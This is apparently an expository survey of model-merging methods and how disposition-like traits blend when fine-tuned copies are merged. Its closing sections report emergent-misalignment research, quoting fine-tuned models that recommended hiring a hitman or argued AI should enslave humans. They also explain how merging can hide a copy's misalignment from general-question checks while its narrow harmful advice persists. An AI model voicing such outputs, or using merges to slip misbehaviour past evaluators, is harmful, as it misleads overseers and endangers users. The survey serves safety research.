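Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changes nearly all the weights a little, so averaging usually balances several changes to the same weight. Reinforcement learning targets narrower behaviour and leaves many weights unchanged. When only one agent has changed a weight, averaging just makes that change smaller. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding only one agent's unique changes to the base model. The model improved considerably on that agent's tasks, with almost no harm to the other tasks. Much of the improvement disappeared when they cut those changes to a third, as averaging three agents would.

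Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats each weight according to how many agents changed it:

- If no agent changed the weight, RAM leaves it alone.
- If several did, RAM averages their changes, leaving out the agents that made none.
- If only one did, RAM keeps the change in full.

A variant, RAM+, also enlarges the unique changes to make up for what an agent loses when RAM averages its shared ones. Suppose averaging costs a share r of the benefit from the shared changes. To restore the total benefit, the factor λ on the unique changes must satisfy

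(1 − r)·shared + λ·unique = shared + unique

which gives λ = 1 + r·(shared/unique). Yuan and colleagues estimate this ratio by counting weights, which assumes that every changed weight contributes about equally. They set r to 0.1 and cap the ratio at 2. In the example, C has two shared changes and one unique change, so λ = 1.2 and the lone 9 becomes 10.8. The coding agent's ratio would be about 15, so the cap gives it 1.2 as well.

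Yuan and colleagues tested the merged models on 12 tasks, four for each agent's specialty. The base model averaged 48.7, task arithmetic 58.3, TIES 60.0 and the better of two DARE variants 63.3. RAM averaged 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6. The original agents averaged 64.4 when each was scored only on its own four tasks, so RAM and RAM+ both did slightly better than the agents they were merged from.

The lead over the specialists is fragile. Yuan and colleagues compared values of r for RAM+ on these same 12 tasks. RAM+ did best with r = 0.1, and the other values gave 65.4 to 65.8. On larger sets of tests, RAM and RAM+ scored slightly below the specialists in coding, tool use and memory, although RAM still beat the other merging methods in all three. DARE's strong result also fits poorly with the argument that random dropping is especially harmful to changes learned by reinforcement.

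### Is a lone change worth keeping?

RAM's treatment of lone changes is controversial. Crisostomi describes Consensus Merging, which removes changes that matter to only one task, on the grounds that these "selfish" weights harm the other tasks. It would set the lone 9 to zero, whereas RAM+ would raise it to 10.8. Both methods improved task scores in their developers' experiments, so whether a lone change is worth keeping seems to depend on the copies being merged. For three copies with different caregivers, the lesson that authorities can be unreliable might be a lone change. A harmful tendency that only one copy picked up might also be a lone change, and RAM would preserve both.

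A zero in a task vector is also ambiguous. The weight may be irrelevant to the copy, or the base model's value may already have suited it. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, looked for weights of the second kind. For pairs of image tasks, they selected weights that had barely changed in training on the first task and had changed a lot in training on the second, if performance on the first task was highly sensitive to them. Fewer than 2% of the weights met these criteria.

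Shi and colleagues then added the second copy's changes, multiplied by 30, to those weights alone. Accuracy at recognizing car models fell from 86.5% to 5.0%. When they did the same to an equal number of weights with low sensitivity, accuracy fell only to 77.9%. Real merges don't multiply changes by 30, so their test on ordinary merges of two copies better indicates the practical damage. Resetting only the sensitive weights in these merges to the base model's values raised the first task's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the examples they highlight.

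This matters for dispositions because a copy's good behaviour may depend on what its training left unchanged. If the base model is already patient, a warm caregiver training a copy may have little to correct, and the copy's task vector will barely reflect its patience. A method that uses only task vectors then can't protect that patience from the other copies' changes.

### Merging real collections of copies

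Most tests of merging methods use models fine-tuned for clearly separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested a harder, more realistic case. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 fine-tuned copies of each, published by different people. They merged random sets of 2 to 12 copies and measured average accuracy on 16 standard benchmarks.

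The tests covered task arithmetic, TIES, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, as well as Model Stock, which moves only part of the way from the base model to the average of the copies, and Subspace Boosting, which strengthens weak patterns after another method has merged the copies. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | Merging 2 copies | Merging 12 copies |
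|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

The copies scored 1.11 points below their base models on average, and only a quarter of them beat the base. Yet every task arithmetic merge of six or more copies beat the base model. Merging all 12 also beat the best single copy for three of the four base models, though for the two Qwen models even the best copy was worse than the base. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where the merge scored 0.58 points below one unusually strong copy.

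The winning method amounted to averaging, because the software that Hitit and colleagues used divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of copies unless the user turns this off. When they turned it off, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the scaling factor.

The copies' task vectors were also nearly perpendicular to one another, which means the copies learned little in common. The average of N perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√N as long as each vector, or 29% for 12 copies. The averaged model therefore stayed close to the base, with a twelfth of each copy's own changes. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved much further from the base and lost accuracy. Model Stock hardly moved, because its formula reduces the step when the copies point in different directions. TIES also made only small changes, because Hitit and colleagues had to scale its result down to a tenth to prevent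 damage.

Averaging thus succeeded here, but it heavily diluted each copy's contribution. That is a good result for someone who wants to turn many mediocre models into a slightly better general one, but much less encouraging for someone who wants a single model to retain what each copy learned.

Hitit and colleagues suggest that TSV-Merge and Iso-C need copies trained on distinct tasks, whose changes form coherent patterns. This would explain why the methods had poor results here but succeeded in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues. In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics copies with three medical ones, and the merged model did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's copies alone.

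### Task scores and general habits

Each method depends on a guess about which changes matter. Averaging works best if disagreements are mostly noise. TIES works best if large changes are important and the direction with the greater total is right, and DARE if most individual changes can be dropped. Iso-C works best if weak patterns deserve as much strength as strong ones, RAM if a change that only one copy made is a valuable specialty, and Fisher weighting if the most important changes are the ones a copy's own predictions are most sensitive to. Researchers used task scores to check these guesses and to choose settings such as the trimming share and the scaling factor. They did not check whether the merged model was as warm, honest or cautious as its parents.

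The closest thing to a general habit in most of these experiments is instruction following, such as keeping to a requested length or format, which, like a disposition, affects answers on nearly every subject. Ramesh and colleagues merged five specialists based on Llama 3.1 8B. Task arithmetic kept the mathematics score almost unchanged, at 81.1 compared with the specialist's 82.1, and the coding score rose slightly, but the instruction-following score fell from 60.8 to 48.8, and to 44.4 with TIES. It fell less in a similar merge based on Gemma 2 9B, from 62.1 to 55.6 with task arithmetic and to 61.2 with TSV-Merge. The score on a safety test rose in both merges, so merging doesn't always weaken general habits.

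Yuan and colleagues found a similar loss in one of two sets of agents. In those based on Llama 3.2 3B, TIES cut instruction-following accuracy from the base model's 69.9% to 58.8%, RAM+ cut it to 66.2%, and task arithmetic cut it only to 68.8%. None of these methods reduced it in the Qwen agents. At least in the Llama agents, task arithmetic preserved instruction following best, though another method preserved specialist skills best.

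As a remedy, Ramesh and colleagues train each specialist a little more before merging, so that it keeps its own answers on its own task but answers like the base model on the other specialists' tasks. With task arithmetic, this raised the Llama merge's instruction-following score from 48.8 to 55.1. But like weight disentanglement, this works only if each copy handles a different kind of question. If a strict copy and a permissive one handle the same questions, training each to answer like the base model on the other's questions would erase the difference that the developer wanted to combine.

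The study by Hitit and colleagues included copies with opposed dispositions. Of the 12 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one had extra safety training and another was "abliterated", meaning that its makers had removed its tendency to refuse requests. The 16 benchmarks covered mainly knowledge and reasoning, and none measured refusals, so the scores don't show which tendency prevailed in the merged models.

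## Do personality traits and trained preferences blend in proportion?

Most of the merging experiments described so far measured skills. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested personality instead. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 10,000 example dialogues each. For each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), they trained one copy toward the high end and another toward the low end. They call the ten resulting task vectors personality vectors.

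To measure the traits, Sun and colleagues told each model to imagine it was a real person and asked it the 44 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire as interview questions. The model answered in its own words, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of ten human raters. This is better than asking a model to pick numbers on a form, but the model is still describing itself when it answers questions such as "Do you worry a lot?" They also had each model write a 300-word self-introduction and counted kinds of words that earlier research had linked to each trait.

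### Scaling one trait

Sun and colleagues made 200 merged models by adding each personality vector to the base model with mixing weights from 0.1 to 2.0. A weight of 0.5 gives the plain average of the trained copy and the base model, so the test also covers merging a copy that has a trait with one that learned nothing new.

The strength of the trait closely tracked the mixing weight, with a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with only 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that strengthens or suppresses individual neurons while the model runs. Mixing weights above 1 made the trait stronger than it was in the trained copy. With the low-agreeableness vector at 1.0, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goals. At 2.0, it called the reader a pawn to be used and thrown away. The model's ability to follow instructions stayed about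 the same over the whole range.

A correlation above 0.9 shows that the trait score closely follows the mixing weight, but not that the two are proportional. Half of a trait's vector gives an intermediate amount of the trait, which may not be half. For example, a score that grew with the square of the weight would still correlate with it at about 0.97. The scale also stops at 5.0, which the high-openness copy already scored, so doubling its vector could not raise the score.

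The traits may scale smoothly because the base model can already display them. Sun and colleagues compared each trained copy's internal activity with that of the base model when prompted to show the same trait. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 in every layer. They infer that the vectors bring out features that pretraining had already created. This fits Rahamim and colleagues' finding that factual corrections survive merging best when the base model was already close to making them. A disposition that the base model can't already imitate might scale less smoothly.

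Personality vectors also worked on copies with other training. One copy had learned to play historical and fictional characters, and it scored 2.4 on extraversion when playing Beethoven. After Sun and colleagues added the high-extraversion vector, its Beethoven score rose to 3.9, and in character it described itself as a social butterfly. A Korean version of the model rose from 3.15 to 4.44 on the same trait, although the vector came from English dialogues. In these merges, however, the personality vector had a mixing weight of 1.4 and the other copy's training only 0.6, so equal weights might have changed the Beethoven score less.

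### Five traits at once

To build a whole personality, Sun and colleagues chose the high or low vector for each of the five traits and added all five to the base model, which gives 32 possible combinations. All five vectors in a merged model had the same mixing weight, between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers went no higher because the models followed instructions less well when the five weights added up to more than 2. The table shows the average correlation between the intended and measured strength of the traits, for Llama and for a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

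| Method | Llama, interview | Llama, self-introduction | Qwen, interview | Qwen, self-introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no merge | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

In the interviews, describing the desired personality in a prompt worked better than any merge. In the self-introductions, Llama's best merge did as well as prompting, but both correlations were weak. Correlations also varied by trait. With task arithmetic in Llama, the correlation was 0.69 for conscientiousness and 0.42 for neuroticism.

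The drop in correlation from above 0.9 to 0.58 probably overstates how much the traits interfere with one another. The single-trait test used mixing weights of up to 2.0, while this one used weights only up to 0.4, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation even without interference.

Some interference is still likely because the vectors overlap. Sun and colleagues report cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors of the copies that Hitit and colleagues collected from different publishers were nearly perpendicular. The personality copies had all trained on dialogues in which someone talks like a person with feelings, so each vector contains that way of talking as well as its trait.

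A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part c, which is the same in all of them, and a part s that belongs to its own trait. Adding five vectors with a mixing weight of 0.4 gives

0.4·[(c + s₁) + … + (c + s₅)] = 2c + 0.4·(s₁ + … + s₅)

The merged model gets twice the trained amount of the common manner but less than half of each trait. This would also explain why instruction following suffered when the mixing weights added up to more than 2, since the common manner would then exceed twice its trained strength. The single-trait test never went above that strength.

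DARE dropped half the entries of each vector here. It helped only a little, perhaps because it doesn't change the amounts of c and s on average.

### Do opposite traits cancel?

If high and low extraversion were exact opposites, subtracting one vector would have the same effect as adding the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by subtracting each vector from the base model. The table shows the interview scores of the base model, the trained copies and the models after subtraction.

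| Trait | Base model | Low copy | High copy | Base minus high vector | Base minus low vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.06 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.02 | 4.89 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.95 | 4.48 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 1.33 | 4.69 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 2.20 | 4.38 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

In Sun and colleagues' results, all ten scores after subtraction are below the base model's. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score by 1.44 points on average, and subtracting a low-trait vector lowered it by 0.55. This contradicts their statement that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score.

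The vectors carry some information about direction, because for every trait the score was higher after subtracting the low vector than after subtracting the high one. But after either subtraction, the models also began to answer that, as an AI, they had no feelings, and a model that denies having feelings will probably get a low rating on most traits, including neuroticism. This fits the simplified picture in which the high vector is roughly c + s and the low vector is roughly c − s, so subtracting either one removes c, the habit of talking like a person. Ilharco and colleagues had more success subtracting a toxicity vector, but they wanted only to weaken a tendency, not reverse it.

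Nobody in this study merged a high copy with the low copy of the same trait. In the simplified picture, their average would be

½(c + s) + ½(c − s) = c

The opposite changes in the trait would cancel, but the merged model would keep what both copies had learned. The trait may still not return to its starting point, because the base model was already agreeable. Training could raise its agreeableness score by only 0.45 in the high copy, while the low copy's score fell by 2.91. If the scores blended in exact proportion, the merged model would score 3.0, more than a point below the base model.

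The same would apply to copies raised by a strict and a permissive caregiver. The merged copy would lean towards whichever caregiver had changed the learner more and keep any habits the two caregivers had in common, rather than return to what the learner was before either upbringing.

### A line of mixtures between two rewards

The personality copies learned by imitating examples, whereas Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tested whether copies trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards can be merged. They fine-tuned one copy per reward from the same starting model and mixed their weights, with a share of λ for the second copy and 1 − λ for the first. Moving λ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of models from only two training runs, and a user can choose among them afterwards. The usual alternative is to train one model on a weighted sum of the rewards,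 which requires a new run for every weighting.

Rame and colleagues judged the mixtures by the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models for which no other model scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Suppose a warm copy scores 8 for warmth and 2 for candour, a candid copy scores 2 and 8, and a mixture of the two scores 6 and 6. All three are on the frontier, because switching from one to another raises one score and lowers the other. A model that scores 5 and 4 is not on it, because the mixture beats it on both. If someone then trains a model that scores 7 and 7, the mixture is no longer on the frontier either.

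A mixture can therefore be better than proportional without being the best possible. The halfway point between the two copies' scores is 5 and 5, so a mixture that scores 6 and 6 beats a proportional blend but is worse than a model that scores 7 and 7. Rame and colleagues tested the first claim by comparing mixtures with the straight line between the copies' scores, and the second by comparing them with models trained directly on combined rewards.

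In the main language experiment, LLaMA-7b learned to summarize news with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The mixtures scored above the straight line and came close to the directly trained models. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, so smaller numbers are better. The area for news was 0.367 for mixtures and 0.340 for direct training, and for Reddit posts it was 1.176 for mixtures and 1.186 for direct training. In image captioning, with one reward for matching single words and another for recall, both methods scored 0.140.

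The results held for other kinds of model. When two copies of an image generator were trained on different aesthetic rewards, the mixtures beat direct training. Giving 10% or 20% of the weight to the second copy raised the score on the first copy's own reward. The experiment closest to a disposition used a simulated humanoid that learned to run. The copy that Rame and colleagues call "risky" received a reward for speed alone, while the "cautious" copy also received a penalty for forceful movements. Their mixtures scored above the straight line between the two copies' scores, although a humanoid trained directly on the average of the two rewards did slightly better.

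Many of the language rewards, however, were similar. For answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in their architecture and training. Merging copies trained toward the same goal is close to making an ordinary model soup. Completeness and accuracy also conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.

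### How closely do the rewards follow the mixing weight?

In the captioning experiment, the single-word reward changed linearly with λ, as a proportional blend would predict, while the recall reward followed a quadratic curve. Such a curve arises naturally near an optimum. Suppose each reward is highest at its own copy's weights and falls with the square of the distance from them. If each copy scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's, the mixtures score

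R₁ = 1 − λ²  and  R₂ = 1 − (1 − λ)²

At the midpoint, both rewards are 0.75, rather than the 0.5 that proportional blending would give. Reward falls slowly near an optimum, so averaging halves each copy's change but preserves three quarters of its advantage.

This calculation assumes that a reward is equally sensitive to changes in every weight. If warmth depends mainly on some weights and candour on others, the best compromise takes the first group from the warm copy and the second from the candid one, which no single λ can do. Rame and colleagues bound this shortfall in terms of M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to the same weight. In the example, when a user values both rewards equally, the best mixture falls short of the optimum by at most 0.03 if M is 2 and at most 0.17 if M is 10.

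They also found that merging did relatively better when the rewards were similar. In one test they added a third copy of the image generator, trained to avoid images that a filter would flag as unsafe. The filter flagged poor images less often, so this reward worked against the two aesthetic ones. Training directly on all three rewards then worked better than averaging the copies.

A merged model's text can change suddenly even when its scores change smoothly. Rame and colleagues printed eleven summaries of one news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, with λ rising in steps of 0.1 from 0 (the completeness copy) to 1 (the accuracy copy). All the summaries from 0 to 0.7 mention that the United Nations and the US embassy declared parts of the country off limits, while those from 0.8 onwards leave this out. A summary either mentions a fact or omits it, so a gradual change in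 the model's preferences can appear as a sudden change in what it writes. The same could happen when a merged model decides whether to enforce a rule.

### Why the best compromise may not be a mixture

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) proves that rewarded soups are not always optimal, because for some ways of weighting the rewards, the best model is not among the mixtures. The counterexample is a tiny network that chooses among three responses, each with a probability of one third before training. Each of three rewards gives one point for a different response. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, called the KL divergence, for moving away from the original probabilities. Developers often use this penalty to stop reinforcement learning from changing a model too much.

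The network gives each response a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The best copy for the first reward gives the three responses scores of 1, 0 and 0, so it picks the first response 58% of the time. The best copies for the second and third rewards favor the second and third responses in the same way. If a user gives the three rewards weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal scores are also 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

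Merging can't produce these scores, because the network computes each one by multiplying two weights. In each copy, both weights are 1 for the highest-scoring response and 0 for the others. Mixing the copies in shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ multiplies both weights for each response by the matching share, so the merged scores are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². To reach 1/3 and 2/3, the second and third shares would have to be 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to more than 1. Raising all three scores by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, but it would require even larger shares.

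| Response | Ideal compromise | Merge with shares 0, 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | 27% |
| Second | 32% | 30% |
| Third | 45% | 42% |

The merged model ranks the responses correctly, but its preferences are too weak. The cause is the same squaring that shrinks each copy's correction when a developer averages the two factors of a LoRA adapter separately. Agnihotri's theorem shows that such failures exist, but not that they are large or common. In this example the loss is small.

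Averaging the copies' scores instead of their weights would have given exactly 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Under the KL penalty, averaging the scores always gives the ideal compromise, which multiplies the copies' probabilities together after raising each to the power of its share. Merging the weights therefore comes close to the ideal whenever it comes close to averaging the scores. By the local argument, this should happen when the copies have stayed near the base model. The copies in the counterexample, by contrast, learned their preferences from scratch, each with its own pair of weights.

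A more serious problem arises without a suitable penalty. Agnihotri also describes a model with four possible responses and two rewards. Each copy always gives the response that its own reward rates highest and the other rates badly. Of the remaining two responses, one scores half a point on both rewards and would be the ideal compromise, and the other scores zero on both. Neither copy ever gives these responses, so swapping their scores would not change the copies. No method that uses only the copies can therefore identify the compromise.

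*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) had already proved a general version of this result. Without a penalty that keeps the probability of every response above zero, every method that combines only the trained models can fail by an arbitrarily large amount. The KL divergence is such a penalty, so each copy still gives some probability to its second and third choices. A good compromise needs this information, which a copy would have lost if it had learned only its caregiver's favourite response to each situation.

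### A merge that failed

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, report a much larger failure in practice. They trained two control networks to make a simulated cheetah run, starting both from the same initial weights. They trained each network on a reward model learned from the choices of a different automated teacher. One teacher preferred speed, and the other preferred a slower gait that saved energy. The table shows how well mixtures of the two networks satisfied each teacher, averaged over five repetitions.

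| Share of teacher B's network | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

At the midpoint, each teacher's return was only about a third of what it was with the 20% mixture. In a normal compromise, one teacher gains as the other loses, so a drop for both is the pattern of a loss barrier. Adikari and colleagues don't list the returns of the two original networks, so the full size of the drop is unclear.

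Their main method, which trains a set of networks with different priorities on both teachers' rewards, gives a rough idea of what was possible. The best compromise in this set scored 4,886 on their index, which gives two thirds of the weight to the less satisfied teacher. The midpoint merge scores about 600 by the same formula. The comparison favors the trained set because its score comes from the best run, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

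Conflict between the teachers does not explain the failure well either. One teacher's reward gave 60% of the weight to the first component and 40% to the second, and the other teacher's reversed these weights, so they agreed on a good deal. Rame and colleagues merged humanoid models without trouble, even though the models' rewards differed in whether they penalized forceful movement at all.

A more likely explanation is what the copies had learned before they separated. Rame and colleagues first trained one humanoid to run for 500 million steps, using a mild penalty between those of the two later rewards, then trained each copy for only 100 million more steps on its own reward. Adikari and colleagues describe giving their cheetah networks the same initial weights but no shared training in how to run, so each network probably learned to run on its own. This matches what Frankle and colleagues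 found for image networks that split too early in training. Adikari and colleagues also suggest that averaging works only if the models stay in one connected region of weights.

The two experiments also differ in the simulated body, the learning algorithm and the source of the rewards, among other things. A proper test would train one simulated cheetah to run, copy it, and only then assign teachers to the copies. Still, every success in this section began with a capable model. Llama could already hold a conversation and LLaMA-7b could follow instructions, so further training only had to adjust how the copies did these things.

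Copies can also drift too far apart after a good start. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, argue that a single merge at the end may perform poorly on every reward if conflicting rewards have driven the copies apart. Their method merges the copies every m steps and restarts each from the merged model. Merging after every step amounts to training on the combined reward, while merging only at the end gives a rewarded soup. The best interval depends on the task. In the example of the three caregivers, each would have a copy of the learner for only a short time between merges. The copies would stay close enough to average, but each would have little time to develop a distinct character.

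## What happens to a disposition that only one copy has learned?

In a plain average of N copies, a change that only one copy made shrinks to 1/N of its size, but the resulting behaviour may not shrink in proportion. The best evidence on how much of the behaviour survives comes from *emergent misalignment*, the broadly bad behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. Safety researchers have produced it in many separately trained copies.

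### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband, or argued that AI should enslave humans. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports.

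The effect seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Betley and colleagues didn't find similar misalignment when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They also didn't find it in models trained to comply with harmful requests.

One explanation is that the base model can imitate a malicious character, and training on different kinds of bad advice strengthens this character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated training domains share a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

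Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found overlap in the network's components too. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the attention heads, which move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the base model's output cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. These heads therefore cause some of the misalignment but not all of it, especially in the medical copy.

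Emergent misalignment is also less uniform than the first reports suggested. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the eight questions that most studies use, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions, even though they had become more discriminatory.

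Training details also matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two of the models became misaligned with both seeds. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, so stopping early avoided it in most cases with little loss in coding performance. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. These results are compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights, and the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion.

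Even superficial features of the data can change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it from later bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to partly predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer a question. Comparing misalignment rates between studies is therefore risky, so the most useful merging experiments compare a merged model with the models it was merged from.

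### Parents that share the tendency, and parents that don't

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied merging using LoRA adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. The base models were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The medical and financial copies had learned different narrow harms but the same broad tendency.

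They merged a misaligned copy either with the other misaligned copy or with a harmless adapter trained on an unrelated task. They first rescaled the harmless adapter's changes to the same size as the misaligned copy's. A second model judged the merged model's answers to general questions. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remains as the partner's mixing weight rises.

| Base model and partner | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
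|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned copy with a harmless one in equal parts, the result misbehaved at about 1% of the misaligned copy's original rate, although it contained half of that copy's changes. When they merged two misaligned copies, the result misbehaved at 83% to 96% of the weighted average of its parents' rates, across all the mixing weights they tested.

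The local argument helps explain why half the change can leave so little of the behaviour. For copies that have stayed close to the base model, an equal merge averages the scores behind their probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the two parents' odds and taking the square root. Suppose one parent gives a bad answer 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the other 0.1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 999. The merged model's odds are

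√(1/4 × 1/999) ≈ 1/63

which is a rate of 1.6%. Averaging the two rates would have given 10%. If both parents give the bad answer 20% of the time, the merged model does too. This treats a whole answer as a single choice, so it is only a rough picture, but it reproduces both halves of the pattern.

The disposition may not have disappeared as completely as the 1% figure suggests. Zhou and Rodolà counted only answers that scored below a cut-off on the judge's scale, so a milder form of the tendency could persist above it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the personality scores were averages on a five-point scale, and they changed smoothly with the mixing weight.

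### The narrow harm outlasts the broad one

A copy trained on bad medical advice learns to give such advice and, as a side effect, behaves badly on other topics too. Zhou and Rodolà measured both behaviors with matching sets of eight questions. For example, a general question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" has a medical version asked by a doctor and a financial version asked by an adviser.

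As the share of a harmless partner in the mix increased, the broad tendency faded first. When the partner's mixing weight was 40%, the medical copy of Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its narrow harm. Across four copies and seven mixing weights, the copies kept significantly more of their narrow harm than of their broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. In most of the other six, there was so little or so much dilution that a gap was unlikely to appear. The pattern was the same with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and the other on retrieving information.

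Zhou and Rodolà attribute the gap to redundancy, meaning that a copy stores its narrow harm in more overlapping ways. To test this, they deleted random parts of each copy's task vector without merging the copies, and the narrow harm again survived better, in all 30 comparisons.

But a stronger starting tendency could produce some of the gap without any redundancy. Suppose one copy shows the narrow harm 80% of the time and the broad one 20% of the time, and its partner shows each 0.1% of the time. If the partner's mixing weight is 25%, the odds calculation predicts that the merged model keeps 42% of the first copy's rate of narrow harm and 30% of its rate of broad harm. Random deletion shrinks the task vector too, so the same explanation could apply there.

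The merging method also made a difference. With a partner's mixing weight of 10%, averaging kept 85% of both habits in Qwen, while TIES kept only 48% of the broad one and 66% of the narrow one. The two methods that elect signs, TIES and its combination with DARE, weakened the habits most, while DARE alone did about as well as averaging. Trimming was probably not the main cause, because a method that trims small changes but doesn't elect signs kept 76% of the broad habit and 82% of the narrow one. Keeping only the largest quarter of the copy's own changes preserved 74% and 86%.

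### Why a merge can look safer than it is

These results mean that a developer who checks a merged model only with general questions may find almost no misalignment and conclude that merging has made a suspect copy safe, even though the model still gives some of the bad medical advice that copy was trained to give. The broad misbehaviour that would have warned the developer disappears before the bad medical advice does.

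Diluting the training data instead of the weights has a similar effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even with 90% insecure code, misalignment on the usual questions stayed below 0.4%. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data.

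They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These paired questions are very similar to the ones Zhou and Rodolà used. Their "narrow harm" may therefore include some of this context-dependent misalignment as well as bad medical advice. A developer should test a merged model in the settings where its parents learned their dispositions, which requires knowing what those settings were.

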